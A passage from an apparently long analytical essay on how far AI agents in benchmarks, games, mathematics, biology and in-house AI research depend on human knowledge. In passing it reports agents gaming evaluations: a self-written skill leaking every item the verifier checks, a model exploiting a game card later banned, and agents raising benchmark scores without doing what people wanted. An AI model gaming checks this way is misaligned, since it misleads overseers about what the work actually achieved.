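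Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Accurate predictions of experimental results could help there. But 21 percent arose because researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality, and no experiment will show whose weights were right. A model that learns to match such labels may learn only the habits of a group. *TASTE* reports signs of this. When Baig and colleagues included examples of past preferences, models often looked for which techniques particular researchers liked.

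Comparing models with a whole field instead of ten researchers reduces the influence of individual habits but not of fashion. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. A proposal better than anything the field went on to do would also have scored badly. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* measures a paper's value by how quickly it gathers citations, which requires no experts but rewards work on already popular topics.

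Predicting a result and judging whether a question matters are separate skills. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a new training method will raise a benchmark score by two points. A laboratory then knows what it would get for six months of work, but not whether those two points are worth having. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems as part of research taste, but they did not test that skill, and all eight of their problems came with the goal already chosen.

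*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tries to measure separately how well AI models choose research questions and how well they design studies to answer them. Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing who had written each one. They preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released in 2026 to his. They found most of the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. Some of his papers are decades old, so the models' designs had the benefit of newer methods, but the papers' age may have mattered less when graders compared the questions.

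The human graders, who were doctoral candidates in American politics, agreed reasonably well on designs but did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. Hall and Myers doubt that a model could outperform people at judging questions when people have no common standard for them. They also suggest that researchers may value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, people would keep choosing the questions even if models became good at choosing them. This reason is close to Heidari and Mohseni's, that a community should decide for itself what to pursue.

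## Experiments that vary how much human knowledge the system receives

A contest between AI and experts shows which does better, but not how far the AI depends on what experts know. To find that out, researchers can give one system the same task with and without a piece of human knowledge, and keep the tools, the budget and the verifier the same. If $p_1$ is the share of attempts that succeed with the knowledge and $p_0$ the share that succeed without it, the knowledge is worth

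$$\Delta = p_1 - p_0.$$

The manufacturer could try this by adding the clerk's sentence about the foundry to its system's instructions and rerunning last year's invoices.

The difference in performance with and without added human knowledge can be a misleading measure of how much a task depends on that knowledge. Extra text may lead a model to work longer, whatever the text is about, or it may contain the answer, such as a note to pay invoice 4471. If the model learned the same thing in training, the difference will be near zero even though the task is impossible without that knowledge. A model can also have the knowledge and use it badly, as happened in Owen and Bye's experiment, where the agents already had knowledge of the technique they had to match.

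### Procedures

AI developers use the word "skill" for a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can open while it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how skills affect agents' performance on 87 tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Eighteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task three times with skills written by people and three times without skills, for a total of 9,396 attempts.

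The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

To compare strong and weak systems, Li and colleagues also calculated what fraction of the possible improvement each one achieved, as Chen and colleagues did for their benchmarks. With the skills, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands scaffold rose from 51.5 to 67.3 percent, a gain of 15.8 points out of a possible 48.5, or about a third. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, rose from 16.0 to 20.1 percent, about a twentieth of its possible improvement. A weak model may be unable to use instructions that help a strong one. There was no clear sign that human instructions were becoming unnecessary for the systems that did best without them. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points in OpenHands, and GPT-5.5 gained 19.7 in OpenAI's Codex.

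One task was to identify flood-risk stations from US Geological Survey river-flow records. Without the skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical curve, and they passed 1.9 percent of the time. With the skill, which named the Survey's standard curve and explained how to fit it, they passed 68.5 percent of the time. Hydrology textbooks describe this curve, so it was probably in the models' training data, but the agents did not identify it as the right curve for the task.

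Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in office work (12.6), software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues think this is because training data contains fewer specialised scientific procedures than code or mathematics.

The average gain probably overstates what written procedures would add to ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and they took their skills from the best quarter of those in circulation. They also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length. If extra text alone were responsible for the gain, one would expect longer skill sets to help more, but the shorter half added about 20 points and the longest group only 0.7. This comparison is limited because the longest group covers just five tasks and the groups contain different tasks.

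The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed, and agents followed it when they could have found a simple solution. Agents can also fail to use good instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested 84 of the tasks under three arrangements: telling the agent to read the human-written skills, letting the agent choose whether to read them, and mixing them with irrelevant skills. Performance dropped substantially across the three, although the same human knowledge was available in each.

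Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the instructions itself. In one session, an agent studied the task and, without solving it, wrote a skill. An agent in a fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. All three systems tested this way did worse than with no skill, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier edition of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents changes to the tasks since then, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

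This result is weaker evidence for human knowledge than it looks. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with two of the systems, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skill. In another case, an agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its instructions but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The clearest success was a leak, in which the agent's skill listed every item the verifier would check. The agents also wrote their skills before practising the task and seeing the results, whereas people usually do both before they write a good manual.

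### Facts about the situation

One of the self-written skills failed because of a single wrong fact. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The agent wrote in its skill that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion, so the answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. Scan files of this type do not record their units, so the human skill supplied a fact that the agent could not have worked out from the coordinates. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well.

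Facts also affected results elsewhere in *SkillsBench*. On a task about earthquakes, an agent used the right formula for distance but the wrong coordinates for the edge of a tectonic plate, and answered 3,562 kilometres instead of 3,878. Two of the ten skills with the largest effects named the official source of some data and explained a quirk in its format. But each skill mixes facts with procedures, so the pass rates do not isolate the effect of either.

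The benchmark also leaves out the kind of fact that the clerk knows. Li and colleagues required every skill to apply to a whole class of tasks, to stop contributors from slipping in the answers. This rule was sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes facts such as an agreement with one foundry. The results therefore provide little evidence about the private facts on which Hayek's argument depends.

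### Strategy

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) also tested the effect of expert advice on AI agents. It used Earthborne Rangers, the board game that Kirgis and colleagues cited as evidence that models do not learn from practice. In the game, a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part used for the test. Epoch AI gave agents the rules, a database of the cards and a map, and had them play repeatedly. In a second setup, the agents also received all the strategic and tactical advice that one experienced player could think of.

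The guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, and all three models still scored far below the player, who scored about 20. Epoch AI considered this a modest effect, given that the guide was close to an answer key.

The agents' ordinary play suggests a reason. Damage removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. A player can know that avoiding damage matters and still misjudge which creature to deal with on a given turn.

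In late July 2026, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommends a particular deck and lists the steps for a high score. The new guide had a larger effect. These models could therefore follow specific steps better than they could apply general advice, which fits the SkillsBench finding that agents gain most from short, specific instructions.

Newer models can get some of the same benefit from practice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which the group updates as models improve, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setup when it had ten games instead of two, with no guide. Other leading models gained two or three, about as many as the first guide gave the older models, though the scoring method changed in between. GPT-6 Astra also found a way to use one card to avoid most of the game's difficulties. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests had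 used the same approach, but no earlier model had exploited the card fully, and Epoch AI has since banned it. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings over long tasks appears to double about every three months.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without stated rules or goals. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than people need the first time they see it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a scaffold built by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. In it, the model decides which parts of the screen are objects, writes the rules it suspects as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. With this scaffold, Sol scored 95.35 percent, partly because games that went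 badly got a second attempt with more reasoning. People had supplied a general method of inquiry but no information about any particular game.

GPT-6 Astra then did much of this without the special scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 percent on a separate set of games, where Sol had scored 7.78 percent, using a standard scaffold that let it keep notes. It wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. When the scaffold also preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, the score rose to 99.9 percent. Better memory produced this 37-point gain, so the human method in Zeng and colleagues' scaffold may not account for all of that scaffold's effect.

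The best-known case of a machine succeeding without human strategy is in Go, one of the games Sutton cites in "The Bitter Lesson". DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to predict moves from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* the following year, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

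AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so that score does not isolate the effect of the human games. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the same network on human games. The version trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. The human games helped at first but then became a handicap. People still supplied the exact rules and scoring method, and told the program that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Because a computer could determine the winner at once, AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million practice games in those three days. A purchasing office cannot practice a year of dealing with its suppliers in this way.

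### Starting code and ideas in research

The AI Scientist offers a rougher comparison. Its first version started from a template, a working program that people had written, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposed variations on the template and ran up to five experiments in order. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes this dependence on templates as a significant limit on the system's autonomy.

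*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which writes its own starting code and can fetch datasets from a public collection. For the workshop submissions, its developers gave it only the workshop's broad theme, and it wrote the paper that scored above the acceptance threshold without a human template.

It is harder to tell how much the templates had helped, because the later version also explored many experiments in parallel and used more computing power. Yamada and colleagues found that running more experiments improved the papers. The developers had also moved some of the human knowledge into the scaffold by dividing the research into four stages: getting a prototype to work, tuning it, running the main experiments, and removing components to see which ones mattered. They listed ten example datasets in the instructions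 and picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit the papers.

Chen and colleagues' fixed-target experiment allows a cleaner comparison. Their agents gained nothing from human researchers' ideas but did worse in the one run without a literature survey, so background knowledge seems to have helped more than the ideas did. The agents could see from a score which ideas worked, so they could discard bad advice and needed little good advice.

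### The standard of success

Some of the benefit that Li and colleagues measured came from knowledge of how the work would be judged, more than from knowledge of the work itself. Among the ten skills with the largest effects, one gave the exact file format that the verifier would inspect, and three described a property of the answer that the verifier would test. An office worker has similar knowledge after learning that the finance director rejects any report without a summary page. Li and colleagues advise people who write skills to concentrate on such details when an agent cannot infer them.

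Models can sometimes discover the standard for themselves. The agents in Earthborne Rangers had to find out which achievements counted as objectives, and players of the ARC-AGI-3 games are not told the goals. But in both cases the designers had set the goals in advance, and the program contained a standard that a player met by finishing a level or completing an objective. A file of invoices contains no such standard for the foundry's survival.

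In Chen and colleagues' experiment on prompt injection, a method that did well on the agents' only benchmark failed on two others. This experiment comes closest to varying only the standard for judging results. Giving agents human ideas had a small effect by comparison, which suggests that in research with a score, people's knowledge matters more for choosing the score than for improving it. A similar test for office work would give agents the same records and procedures each time and change only the description of a good result. One group might learn only that invoices must match their paperwork, and another that the company also wants its suppliers to stay in business.

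## Reported discoveries in mathematics and biology

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. These successes are case reports rather than experiments, because nobody gave the same system the same problem with less human help. But open problems have one advantage over benchmarks, because a solution nobody has found can't be in the instructions or the training data.

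### A conjecture about quantum computers

Some quantum algorithms are far faster than any known method for ordinary computers, usually because the data contain a hidden pattern that the algorithm can exploit. Random data almost never contain such a pattern. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that would settle whether a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

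They did not ask the question in that form. Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum computer looks at a string of 0s and 1s $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by estimating the polynomial from a few of the bits. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

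$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

The influence of a bit is the change in $f$ when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 inputs. Flipping $x_4$ always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_3$ is 0.01. Flipping $x_1$ changes $f$ by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same goes for $x_2$. An ordinary computer should read $x_4$ first, because $f$ is between 0.6 and 0.9 if $x_4$ is 1 and between 0.1 and 0.4 if it is 0, so that bit alone is enough to tell which answer is more likely.

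Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that there is always a bit worth reading, however long the string. If $v$ is the variance of the polynomial and $d$ its degree, then

$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f) \ge c\left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^k$$

for some fixed positive numbers $c$ and $k$. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, fills in its value and repeats. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is nearly constant and the computer knows roughly what the quantum computer would answer.

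Physical Superintelligence, a startup, ran its research system on the conjecture, using a non-public model from Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The closest human result was a special case that Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved in August 2026.

People had chosen and framed the problem, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The framing was a substantial achievement that turned a question about quantum computers into one about polynomials, and some of the people who worked on it hardly cared about quantum computing. The AI found the method, though it drew on published ideas, including some by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks that people would very likely have found a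 proof within some years. The case therefore shows that an AI system can find a method before anyone understands how to solve the problem, but not that the proof was beyond human reach.

Aaronson accepted the proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through it. Those experts included Blanc and three colleagues, who wrote a shorter exposition. Their work added little evidence that the theorem is true, but it made the proof easier to learn from. For example, they explained that the proof combines several lines of work on Boolean functions and probability, which other researchers may now be able to use together.

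Understanding the theorem's statement mattered more immediately. A computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had ended hopes of quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers do things ordinary ones can't. Aaronson had not followed the proof, but he understood the statement well enough to point out that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers.

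### Two counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture is about reversing a calculation. Take two numbers $x$ and $y$, and compute $u = x + y^2$ and $v = y$. Anyone who knows $u$ and $v$ can recover the original numbers, since $y = v$ and $x = u - v^2$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Here it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

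everywhere. A determinant other than zero guarantees that the map is reversible close to a given point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked, in effect, whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole, by another polynomial map.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that has a constant determinant and cannot be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that his announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map was easy to check because a computer can work out the determinant, and two different inputs with the same output prove that the map is irreversible. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*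 checks it in a few lines of code. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

People still cannot fully explain why this map works. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) accounts for the combinations of variables in the map but calls their coefficients an open problem. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Roytburg (2026) asks how much such a result is worth if nobody understands how the AI got it. The result is as useful as any other counterexample for finding out whether the conjecture is true, but much less useful for finding out which other maps with a constant determinant are irreversible.

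The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace of an operator $T$ is a smaller space $M$ whose points stay in $M$ when $T$ moves them, so that $T(M) \subseteq M$. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every operator has at least one invariant line through the origin. Mathematicians use invariant subspaces to break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

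Spaces with infinitely many dimensions are less well behaved. The operator

$$S(a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots) = (0, a_1, a_2, \dots)$$

shifts an infinite list of numbers one place to the right. It has no invariant line, but it does have an invariant subspace, because it turns any list beginning with zero into another list beginning with zero. For decades mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. (A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, a bounded operator never stretches a point by more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains all its limit points.)

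Claude constructed an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that an internal research model at Anthropic found the five-page proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, the model had read a construction from OpenAI, which had solved an easier version of the problem in October. OpenAI's operator consisted of blocks separated by projections that commute with it. If a projection $P$ commutes with an operator $T$, then $T(Px) = P(Tx)$, so $T$ maps the range of $P$ into itself. The range is therefore an invariant subspace of the kind a counterexample must not have. Claude removed the projections and linked copies of the same block by small perturbations.

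Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and Lean accepted a formal version. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to make sure that the statement expresses the original question. An error there could have made the result worthless, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a more general class than Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced each definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. It also deleted the word "closed" from the formal statement, and Lean correctly rejected the proof, because the statement is false without that word.

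The manufacturer could have tested its own verifier this way, by entering a late payment to the foundry and checking whether the verifier flagged it. Whoever designs the test has to understand the question but doesn't need to know the proof.

Human understanding of the invariant subspace problem had also been less reliable than the machine check. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace, then withdrew it when other mathematicians found a gap. Two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, reached the same wrong conclusion.

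Experts can also be wrong about what to expect. The time needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and mathematicians had been trying to find the exponent $\omega$ since the late 1960s. (AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method was for one small size of matrix.) Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that $\omega$ is 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A system that had deferred to those colleagues would have spent its time looking for algorithms with exponents below 9/4, which don't exist.

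### Whether a solution is what mathematicians wanted

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but object to how companies are using it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted in September, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying them until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a large number of true-or-false answers will break this connection between solving problems and understanding. They also argue that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

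Of the five jobs, their complaint is about the goal. Mathematicians used solving a problem as a measure of understanding, and AI companies are now optimizing for that measure directly. This is similar to what the agents did when they raised benchmark scores without doing what people wanted, except that these proofs are correct.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but doesn't think people need to understand a result before using it. He writes that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs are already too long for one person to understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages by many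 people. He therefore sees computer-verified machine proofs as additional tools. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, thinks mathematicians share the blame because their own institutions have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce.

Nguyen is right that people can use a result without understanding its proof. A computer scientist can now stop looking for exponential quantum speedups on random yes-or-no questions without reading the proof. But this does not answer the medallists' worry about where the next good questions will come from. Aaronson and Ambainis could reduce a question about quantum computers to one about polynomials because they understood both subjects. None of these three cases tests whether an AI system could have made that reduction.

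### Biology

Biologists have few questions as exact as the Jacobian conjecture, and no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its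 biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

Both accounts may be true. If so, the agents independently found something that people had already found, which is good evidence of skill but not of AI going beyond what people know. If the search depended on the Copenhagen work or on close guidance, the result is weaker evidence still. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because the earlier work was unpublished.

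As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. A program can establish that a stretch of DNA resembles a known system, but someone has to make the proteins and test them in the laboratory to find out what they do. Before that, someone has to decide which of many possible functions to look for and whether any of them would be useful. In this case, people still have to do much of the framing and nearly all of the judging.

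The laboratory work also depends on know-how that papers leave out. Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote a scientist who told the sociologist Harry Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors did the experiment, but never enough for anyone else to do it. They also cite the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose examples of such "deep craft" include knowing which settings to use and whom to ask down the corridor when something doesn't work.

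Some of that know-how can be written down, as R1's rules were. Anthropic describes a project on rare diseases in which Claude's usual approach to diagnosis differed substantially from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, recorded the diagnostic process step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. Even work on databases requires such know-how. Anthropic warns in a separate article on biological data that an agent can ruin an analysis by taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome.

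AI has done better where a laboratory can measure exactly what people want. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview worked from a long prompt to design binders. These are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have typically needed months per target to design one from scratch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks.

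eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 percent of Mythos Preview's designs for one target, the protein RBX1, worked, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition. That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent, though across different targets. Opus 4.8 also produced 12 designs that bind the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, which lets researchers test the same molecule in animals and people.

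The division of labour resembled that in mathematics. People chose the targets and what to measure, Claude found the designs, and an objective test showed which ones worked. The test was slower and more expensive than Lean, and it measured only binding. A drug company would need to know more, since a protein can bind its target perfectly and still be useless as a medicine.

Adaptyv Bio expects the next step to be a loop in which an AI system designs thousands of molecules, sends them to an automated laboratory and learns from the measurements. That would give AI some of the practice that Reed says it lacks.

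### What case reports leave out

A company that announces solutions to three famous problems may have tried three or three hundred, so nobody can calculate its success rate from the announcements. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from the large set of results OpenAI published in October. He assumes that OpenAI had tried it, which would mean the company failed and did not report the failure.

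Anthropic reported a failed attempt in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). An employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding bound on how many of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Without that improvement, the failure might never have become public. By November, Alpöge and Anthropic had a proof of the full hypothesis.

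Unreported failures matter a great deal to a laboratory estimating how often AI will solve its problems. They matter much less to the strict claim that automation always depends on human understanding of the problem, because one clear success is enough to refute it. The mathematical cases refute that claim for finding a method, unless the earlier mathematics that the systems built on counts as human understanding of the problem. They don't refute it for choosing or framing a problem, because people had done both.

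People's contributions are also hard to reconstruct. Aaronson does not know how much of the proof of his conjecture was due to Physical Superintelligence's scaffold and how much to the model inside it. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that technology companies often keep key details of their work private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, which solved three difficult competition problems in 2024.

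In the conversations that companies have published, the human contribution often looks small but not trivial. Claude was sceptical of its own result on the Riemann zeros and reached it only after what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts". *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes more forceful prompts from a project in which Claude Mythos found flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. The researchers complained that models assume such problems are impossible and don't try. They refused to let Claude change the target, suggested a particular version of AES and insisted on something worth publishing. To write those prompts, they had to know which results other cryptographers would care about and that the model was giving up too early, but they did not have to know how the attack would work.

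## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies now use agents for much of the work of building their next models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of this work. Unlike announcements of solved problems, these measurements cover ordinary work, including many failures. But the companies choose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

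OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents at the company completed without help 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

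This pattern would be unexpected if agents were simply good at execution and bad at judgement. Monitoring a training run takes judgement, such as deciding whether a jump in the error is harmless, while work on inference code is engineering, and a program can measure the code's speed. But when a run is going well, the agent only has to report that, so many of the monitoring successes may have been easy.

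OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same title published in September, explains how the company estimates success. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the time a person would probably have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose that 30 tasks in every 100 are uncertain and agents succeed at 32 of the other 70. This method would give a success rate of 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32 to 62 percent, depending on the uncertain cases. Those cases are probably not a random selection, because it is easier to establish that a crashed program now runs than that an analysis reached the right conclusion. The estimate therefore gives more weight to tasks with a clear test.

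The success rate can also change when the agents don't, because researchers change what they delegate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring and inference code, and the success rates stayed at 79 and 25 percent. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to four tenths, the overall rate would rise from

$$0.1 \times 79 + 0.9 \times 25 = 30.4$$

percent to

$$0.4 \times 79 + 0.6 \times 25 = 46.6$$

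percent, although no agent had improved. Something like this may have contributed to the real increase, since monitoring was one of the uses of agents that grew most noticeably at OpenAI between January and August.

A distortion in the opposite direction is also likely, because researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them. OpenAI found that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could get a cleaner comparison by giving every new model the same set of old tasks. That still would not measure the share of all research that agents can do, because researchers presumably do the tasks they expect agents to fail themselves.

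In the six months before the September report, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI counted the interventions without sorting them by kind, so the count doesn't show how much the agents depended on the researchers' understanding. An intervention could be a researcher telling an agent which of two datasets to trust, which supplies knowledge of the problem, or just restarting a stalled session.

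Agents seem to have learned some process knowledge specific to OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. During 2026, attendance fell, one team stopped holding sessions, and researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Staff say that agents are now very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Little of that infrastructure is public, so the agents probably learned about it from internal code, logs and documents. People wrote much of this material, but they wrote it for their own purposes and did not have to explain it to an agent first. The evidence is partly anecdotal, and software leaves far more written traces than the clerk's arrangement with the foundry. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that local knowledge has to pass through a person who understands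 it.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic measures how much of each kind of work AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Its descriptions are too vague for tracking AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI compiled its own list of over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating them. It rated each task from 0 to 5.

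| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
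| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that future systems may do research in ways that a list of human tasks doesn't cover. For example, AI systems may never need to write a memo summarising their findings if they can pass on the information in some other way.

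By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share had been under 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was rated at least 3, and none was rated 5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much they use AI, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating.

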